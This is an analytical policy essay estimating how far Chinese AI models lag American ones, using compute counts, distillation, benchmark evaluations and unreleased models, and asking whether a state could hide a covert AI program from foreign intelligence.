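Spending is easier to count than chips, at least for companies that publish accounts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investors' website, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about 764 billion dollars on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly 102 billion projected for four Chinese companies.

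The spending ratio is a poor measure of compute. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so their money buys less. Renting distorts the comparison in the other direction. Until early November 2026, Oracle, one of the five American companies, reportedly planned to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, one of the four Chinese ones. If the deal had gone ahead, Oracle's spending would have counted as American, although Tencent would have used the chips.

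### From a chip count to a date

Officials usually want to know a rival's stock of H100-equivalents so they can estimate how many months ahead their own country is, but a modest uncertainty about chips becomes a large one about the length of that lead.

Suppose an analyst thinks a rival has between one and two million H100-equivalents, and that the rival's engineers may get one to three times as much out of each chip as the analyst's lowest estimate. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by efficiency, so the highest plausible value is six times the lowest.

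To convert that sixfold range into time, the analyst needs to know how fast the leader is moving. In recent years, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year and efficiency roughly threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes log 6 divided by log 15, or 0.66 years, which is about eight months. A rival that is level with the leader at the top of the analyst's range is therefore about eight months behind at the bottom. Many estimates put China's entire lag at less than that.

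The full range is eight months wide, and the true value would fall at either end only if the analyst were wrong about both chips and efficiency in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is typically closer to a factor of 3.7, or about six months. These figures also depend on how fast the leader's effective compute grows. If it grew only sixfold a year, the same factor of six would amount to a full year.

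The same arithmetic can convert published estimates of the American compute advantage into months, but the results vary widely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares chip counts. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, give ratios for AI compute in general. The Institute for Progress (IFP) figure of 21 to 49 covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes that none reach China by export or smuggling. The last column assumes that both countries have equal efficiency and put the same share of their compute into their largest training runs, with 15-fold growth a year.

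| Estimate | American advantage | What it compares | Lag it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 to 1 | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 5 months |
| Rhodium Group | 6 to 1 | Compute available, late 2026 | 8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | Compute capacity, late 2026 | 9 months |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | AI compute, late 2026 | 10 months |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 16 to 1 | Compute for training | 12 months |
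| Institute for Progress, earlier estimate | 21–49 to 1 | Compute made in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 13–17 months |

Most of the spread among the estimates comes from what each source counts. CSIS says the gap in compute is larger than the gap in the number of chips. In the Institute for Progress's earlier estimate, the ratio more than doubles depending on whether Nvidia's newest chips work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Units can also confuse readers. CSIS credits China with 4.6 million chips at the end of 2025, and the Institute for Progress credits it with 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, but the match is a coincidence.

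### Better methods

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models are about six months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute. By the arithmetic above, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about a year. Either the Chinese laboratories are using their compute more efficiently or they are getting help that a chip count leaves out.

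Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony that limited access to compute and capital is one of several reasons Chinese companies have concentrated on efficient models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. An analyst who assumed it used them all would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of 18. V3's design came from published research that anyone could use, so it did not give DeepSeek a permanent advantage over American companies.

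A follower also saves compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. They can legally adopt techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work, skip the failed experiments, and buy similar training exercises more cheaply once these exist.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation gives a follower another shortcut. American laboratories now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model trained with these techniques learns a skill through many failed attempts, but a second model can learn much of the same skill from the first one's successful answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000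 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. An estimate based on the inputs to the small model's training would have missed nearly all the compute behind that gain.

American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this with American models, without permission and on a huge scale. The White House's science office made the accusation in an April 2026 memorandum (described in CNAS 2026). In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic attributed such efforts to several developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and that OpenAI linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

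Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Several other leading Chinese laboratories also dispute the claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Anthropic can see who is sending messages to its models unless the senders hide behind intermediaries, so its count of suspicious messages deserves some trust. Its evidence of what a Chinese laboratory did with the answers is weaker, because it cannot see that. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, which fits the accusation, but they could also have picked that up from the many chatbot conversations on the public internet.

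In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept close through distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, but it expects its countermeasures to cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, which suggests that it believes the problem is real.

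Distillation's contribution is much harder to establish. Saif Khan, of the Center for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without it. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold American advantage in compute implies a lead of about 13 months. It observes a lead of about 6.5 months and attributes the difference, roughly half of the expected lead, to distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China would lag by 13 to 14 months if it could not follow American work at all.

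The Institute for Progress's calculation depends heavily on the chip count. If the relevant advantage is 16 to 1, about six months are missing from the expected lead and need another explanation. If it is Rhodium Group's 6 to 1, the expected lead is about eight months, which leaves little for distillation to explain. An analyst who underestimates Chinese compute will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of distillation. Better Chinese methods could also account for the missing months, and this kind of calculation cannot separate their effect from that of distillation.

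Theft is the hardest of these channels to measure. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. He was starting his own company in China, and prosecutors did not charge any of the leading Chinese laboratories. A thief who copied a model's trained parameters would gain far more, because those parameters are the product of all the compute used in training. An analyst who expects a chip shortage to cancel out such a theft would repeat the American mistake of expecting a uranium shortage to hold back the Soviet bomb.

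tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. The division makes no difference to how good a Chinese model is today. It matters for forecasts, because Washington can try to cut off the American part.

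Late in 2026, American companies and officials tried to restrict both distillation and the use of rented chips. Anthropic said its new defenses had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, and the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. A week later, Reuters reported that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. The two measures came so close together that a general slowdown would not show which one had caused it. But Kyle Chan told Voice of America that the defenses against distillation should slow the smaller updates between major releases, while the loss of rented chips should delay the large training runs behind the major releases.

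## How far behind are Chinese models, and what do tests of released models miss?

Once a Chinese laboratory releases a model, foreign analysts can test it instead of inferring its abilities from chips and spending. American and British testers did this many times in 2025 and 2026, and most put the leading Chinese and open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions testers chose and how they counted months. None of them could test unreleased Chinese models.

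### The measured lags

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose parameters are private. The leading open-weight models were then Chinese, so the result is a fair proxy for the Chinese lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags on narrower skills.

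Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only the ability to attack computer systems.

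| Tester and date | Models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 |
| Epoch AI, covering 2023 onward | Best Chinese models, open or closed | Many benchmarks combined | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 | DeepSeek's own choice | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
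| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture | 7 |
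| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6–7 |

CAISI gave no months for GLM-5.2 but named the American models it resembled, so those two figures are the intervals between release dates.

In the newest measurements, from autumn 2026, Chinese models are six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November a projection that they may fall up to nine months behind. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis. American companies give vaguer estimates. Anthropic's May policy essay, *2028* (2026), says the best American systems are "at least several months ahead" and calls such estimates uncertain.

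UK AISI's range of four to seven months somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as a model released five months before it. UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also found that the cyber gap, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

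### From scores to months

To convert a score gap into a time lag, an analyst needs to know how fast the leader's score is rising, because the same gap represents less time when the leader improves faster. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier's index score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, which makes a five-point gap a little over four months. For models that don't reason at length, the rate is six points a year, and the same gap would be ten months.

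The other method is to look up when the leader reached the follower's current score, without using a rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by this method the lag was at least five months. The best American score when K2.6 came out was 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher. At 15 points a year, the rate method also gives a lag of about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That raised the rate method's estimate to a little over six months, while the lookup method's estimate grew by only the three days that had passed.

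The methods agree when the leader improves steadily and diverge after the leader jumps ahead. The lookup method matches the usual meaning of lag, but it doesn't indicate how long the follower will need to reach the leader's newest model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction using the Artificial Analysis index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. By November, Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese scores. That looks like double the 9-point gap in June, but the two may not be comparable because Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its index.

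Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is also shortened by a lenient statistical rule. Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. If the open-weight model instead had to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months. The average score gap in the same period was eight points, which at 15 points a year is also a little over six months. Six months is therefore the better summary of Epoch AI's data for early 2026, and it is much closer to CAISI's figure.

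CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

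Some widely reported gaps are percentages, which cannot be converted into months without more information. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reported a gap of 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. It compared scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4 (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Eleven days later Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both findings can be right, because strong models bunch together near the top of a benchmark that has become easy for them, and the percentage gap is then small however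 long ago the leader got there.

Qian notes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. In Washington, she asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody she spoke to had a clear answer.

### Why a developer's figures look better than a tester's

In its paper on V4, DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months. The paper's benchmark scores alone would make V4 about as capable as American models that were only two months old. CAISI measured a lag of eight months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent, for V4 Pro and two American models.

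| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79 | 63 | 46 |

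V4 Pro is 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on both benchmarks with hidden questions, but almost level with it on GPQA-Diamond. One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models on public benchmark questions, or on very similar exercises, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks it plausible that open-weight developers work harder at improving public scores.

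But the hacking puzzles are public too, and V4 Pro is 14 points behind on them. (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the puzzles.) The three benchmarks with large gaps are all hard, and DeepSeek left them out of its report. The top models had little room left to pull away on GPQA-Diamond. So the difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's comes at least partly from which benchmarks each chose, and these scores don't establish how much of it comes from training on the questions.

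CAISI has a stake in the results, because it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and a long lag makes the controls look effective. The Trump administration also told it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it had not simply run the model badly. UK AISI, which has no part in American export controls, also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cyber tasks.

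First impressions at a launch are less reliable than any of these tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described a model that might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the first results from the British and American institutes, found K3 significantly below the best American models on cyber. The assessment tested only cyber, so it doesn't contradict the praise for K3's other abilities.

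### Uneven ability and fixed test conditions

A single estimate of a model's lag averages over skills in which the lag can differ widely. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74 percent. CAISI weights its five fields equally when it calculates overall ability. An analyst who cared mainly about cyberattacks would calculate a longer lag for that model than one who cared mainly about mathematics.

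An average score can also hide whether a model can finish a task. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage of building an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without ever reaching the last stage, which is to run code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

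Testing conditions can push estimates in the other direction. A model that acts on a computer needs surrounding software to run its commands, keep its notes and feed results back to it, and developers tune this software to their own models. CAISI ran most of its tests with one standard set-up and a fixed limit on text. That makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who spent months fitting tools to one model would get better results from it. UK AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because it did not try to optimize them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends.

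Price also matters. UK AISI limited each attack on its simulated network to the same amount of text, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts help only if the model can succeed, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four American models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. For someone who needs only one success, K3 is closer to the American models than you would expect from its average of 17 steps out of 32.

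A model that is months behind can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes to build attacks that would work on users who had not yet received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but they may not use it.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Companies finish training a model weeks or months before they release it, and they never release some models. To compare the best models the two countries have, an analyst must take the lag measured between released models, add the time by which American companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones, and subtract the equivalent lead for Chinese companies.

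Suppose that the released models are four months apart, that the best American internal model is five months ahead of the public one, and that the best Chinese internal model is three months ahead. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. The real lag would be

4 + 5 − 3 = 6 months.

If unreleased American models were two months ahead of released American ones, and unreleased Chinese models five months ahead of released Chinese ones, the real lag would be 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 month, but public test results would not change. The sum is meaningful only if all three figures are in months of progress at the leader's pace. Tim Fist's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek-V3's lag included part of this adjustment, because he counted from when the American model reportedly finished training.

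Some evidence comes from Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. They used it to find and repair security flaws. CAISI tested it and included the scores in its July report on GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, the best publicly available model in the report scored 41, and GLM-5.2 scored 21, so counting the restricted model nearly doubles the gap. On the hacking puzzles, though, the public GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, and on PortBench the two were about level. An unreleased model's lead can be large in one skill and absent in another, so expressing it as a single number of months is a simplification.

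Chinese analysts had the same problem with Mythos Preview, which they could not test. They had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners published. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. Some indirect evidence was public, since anyone can read Firefox's code, and its developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model than in all of 2025. But the number of bugs fixed depends on how hard the developers were looking, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a test.

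Even the American models that Chinese analysts can use are not quite the ones CAISI tests. CAISI switched off the safeguards that surround the public versions, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking. A Chinese tester who sends the same hacking tasks to the public version may get refusals, and could mistake them for inability. (American testers have less trouble with Chinese models, because open-weight models come without such filters.)

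Epoch AI's index also misses unreleased models, because it omits any model without enough public benchmark results. For example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system announced in May 2026, is labeled "unreleased" in its data and has no score. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and therefore thinks the lag it measures tends to be too short. That follows only if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, which is likely but unproven.

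Each government can learn about unreleased models from its own companies. American officials had CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview but did not know how far China's unreleased models were ahead of its released ones. Officials in Beijing can find out, if they ask, what Moonshot and DeepSeek have not released, but they have to guess what OpenAI and Anthropic have. The two governments could therefore reach quite different estimates of the real lag from the same public tests. Those tests also would not reveal a program that either government was hiding.

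### Are Chinese laboratories publishing less?

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. Alibaba, for example, published the parameters of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) as available only through Alibaba's servers.

Anthropic's claim fits the other leading Chinese developers much less well. DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026 with no restrictions on its use, Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2.6, and Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June. Kimi K2.6 also scored higher on Epoch's index than either Qwen 3.6 Plus or a preview of the larger Qwen 3.6 Max, so China's best measured model in the spring of 2026 was open. Kimi K3 was available only from Moonshot at first, but TechInformed reports that the company later released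 its parameters under a custom license. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with these, and its claim was at best premature. The evidence through the summer of 2026 shows that one large company closed its top models and some license terms became tighter.

If more Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, estimates of their progress would get worse. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own machines, where it can set the conditions and keep its questions private. With a closed model, testers would have to send those questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could see them, and trust that they were testing the same version customers get. The institutes faced similar limits with Kimi K3, which they tested before Moonshot published the parameters. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their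 cyber tests. They based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which left it with a wider margin of error than any other model's, and they did not estimate its lag in months.

Input-based estimates would also be less reliable. Outsiders could check DeepSeek's account of training V3 because they knew the model's size. Epoch AI rates its estimate of the compute used to train V4 Pro as "likely", but its estimate for the closed Qwen3-Max as "speculative". It gives no estimate for many closed American models.

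Less publishing would also distort the measured lag. Suppose, using the same illustrative figures, that the leading Chinese laboratory starts holding each model back for two more months, with no change in its research. The measured lag rises from four months to six, and the Chinese unreleased lead rises from three to five. The real lag is still six months, since 6 + 5 − 5 = 6. Officials in Washington who watched only the public figure would see the American lead grow by half, and might credit export controls or the measures against distillation when only the timing of releases had changed.

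## Could a state hide a large AI program from foreign intelligence?

A company that holds back a model is still publicly known to build AI, and it has an address, staff and customers. A state could run a covert program, hiding the existence of a large AI effort as well as its results. Foreign intelligence services would have to find it through the traces that any big computing project leaves.

### What a large program leaves for outsiders to observe

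| Sign | How outsiders can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | Satellites, and aircraft where they may fly | Works well for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Electricity use | Power companies' records, photographs of power lines | Foreign services rarely have the records |
| Chip purchases | Customs data, sales records, court cases | The trail often breaks when chips change hands abroad |
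| Money | Bank records, public tenders | A ministry need not advertise secret purchases |
| Movement of known researchers | Papers, patents, job histories | People stop publishing for ordinary reasons too |
| Network traffic | Interception and hacking | No published estimate of how reliable this is |
| People who talk | Spies, defectors, whistleblowers | Depends on luck, and a source may be wrong or planted |

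Spreading the work over many sites weakens some of these signs.

Buildings are the easiest sign of an AI program to check from abroad, because satellites can photograph them without the state's permission. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs cooling machinery that few other buildings of its size have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods for finding undeclared computing sites and concludes that satellites reliably find those drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

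The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one piece of software, written by Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the software's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The threshold also doesn't account for owners who try to disguise their sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than any researcher has published.

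Outside researchers can miss even a large data center that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold about 15 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts worldwide. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But for now, outside researchers have not located most of the world's AI chips, so the fact that a site is unidentified is not evidence of a secret program.

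Electricity use could narrow the search. A data center draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office or a shop, and the power company's records show this. A foreign service would need the company's help or have to steal the records. Many innocent sites would also fit the pattern, including other data centers and some cryptocurrency mines and factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some in China.

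Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. About 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counts to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, so its ownership data is vague for the country American analysts most want to understand.

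Investigators can trace smuggled chips too, but only a few of them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is around 500 chips, or less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, found it was also unclear how many chips Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries, although orders to Southeast Asia had surged.

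Spending can also reveal a hidden program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and hiring. China's armed forces also publish a surprising amount about what they buy. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, reports that the largest contract in the records it examined was worth about $55 million, awarded by China's National University of Defense Technology for a cluster of 474 computers. If each computer held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. That is nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small fraction of what Huawei's Horinger site probably holds. Military units also rent computing time, which creates a contract but no shipment for customs officers to notice.

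These records give only a minimum estimate of Chinese military AI work, because a ministry that wanted to hide a program would not put it out to public tender.

Researchers are hard to replace, so tracking them could help reveal a hidden program. An intelligence service could trace careers from the names on papers, as the Hoover Institution did for DeepSeek, and notice when productive specialists suddenly stop publishing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes a similar approach, in which agencies start with the people and organizations most likely to do restricted work, much as they did when searching for secret weapons programs. A halt in publishing would not by itself show that a researcher had joined a secret program, because a new employer may forbid publication.

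Interception and hacking could reveal a lot about a program once an intelligence service knows where to look. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organizations with more than 1,000 people, which can work on one target for years while other officers recruit insiders. The article is about threats to an American project, but American agencies could presumably do the same to a Chinese one. Koopmanschap and Barten list signals intelligence as a possible method but do not estimate how small a site it could detect.

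A large program also needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them may talk, as Adolf Krebs did about the Soviet uranium plant at Elektrostal. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews, which they say have strong precedent, are likely to work well. But they are writing about an agreement between governments, and a potential whistleblower in a country that punishes leaks has much less protection. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap and fill the world with disinformation and noise.

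### How large a program could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest public answer. They think sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. If a state does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, though they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. Their very rough upper bound for a hidden site is about a million chips, which assumes that all the chips whose owners would still be unknown after more tracing are in one place. They say that nobody has studied concealment enough to be confident in such figures.

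A site at the bottom of that range could do serious work. With 10,000 chips as effective as DeepSeek's, the final training run of V3 would have taken about 12 days instead of 57. Yet 10,000 chips is only about 0.2 percent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress credits to China, and 100,000 is about 2 percent, so a hidden program of this size would have far fewer chips than China's companies combined.

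The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a higher estimate with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and check on each other. According to a reader who quotes the estimate in the comments on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

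The figure of 1.5 million applies to the scenario's future, and it is no more than 1.4 percent of the total only if the world has at least 107 million H100-equivalents. In a world with 50 million, the same percentages would give a hidden program between 50,000 and 700,000. The estimate also requires unambiguous evidence for detection, so American agencies could strongly suspect a program that it counts as undetected. It leaves out the chance of detection after the chips have disappeared. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

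The scenario's supporters don't think a hidden program could win. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. This is the supporters' own view, not a separate estimate.

The number of chips needed for a given result is also falling. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that governments probably have good visibility into each other's AI projects as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. If efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, 10,000 chips will do as much two years from now as 90,000 do today. A site small enough to hide would then be much more useful, even if satellites and spies got no worse at finding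 such sites.

Neither estimate gives a length of time, but an analyst willing to guess a yearly chance of detection can calculate how likely a program is to stay hidden for a given period. A program with a 20 percent chance of being found each year has about an even chance of staying hidden for three years. If the yearly chance is 70 percent, it has about a 3 percent chance. This assumes that each year's search is independent of the last, which overstates the chance of detection if the searchers keep looking in the same places with the same equipment.

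### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a covert program of a certain size, and intelligence services then search for a year and find nothing. How far should the analyst's estimate fall?

If 10 of 100 rivals like this one have a program, a year's search that finds such a program 70 percent of the time will expose seven and miss three. It will also find nothing in the 90 rivals without a program, so three of the 93 rivals with empty searches have one. An empty search therefore lowers the probability of a program from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the search would find a program only 20 percent of the time, it misses eight, and the probability falls only to 8 in 98, or about 8 percent.

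This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write *p* for the probability before the search and *d* for the chance that the search would find a real program. After an empty search, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

The formula assumes that the search never reports a program that doesn't exist. The table shows the result for several starting points.

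| Probability before the search | After an empty search that would succeed 20% of the time | After an empty search that would succeed 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% |
| 90% | 88% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Failing to find a program lowers the probability that it exists, at least slightly, unless the search had no chance of finding it or the analyst was already certain. The estimators who treated the failure to find Soviet launch sites as no evidence were in effect assuming that the search had no chance of finding them.

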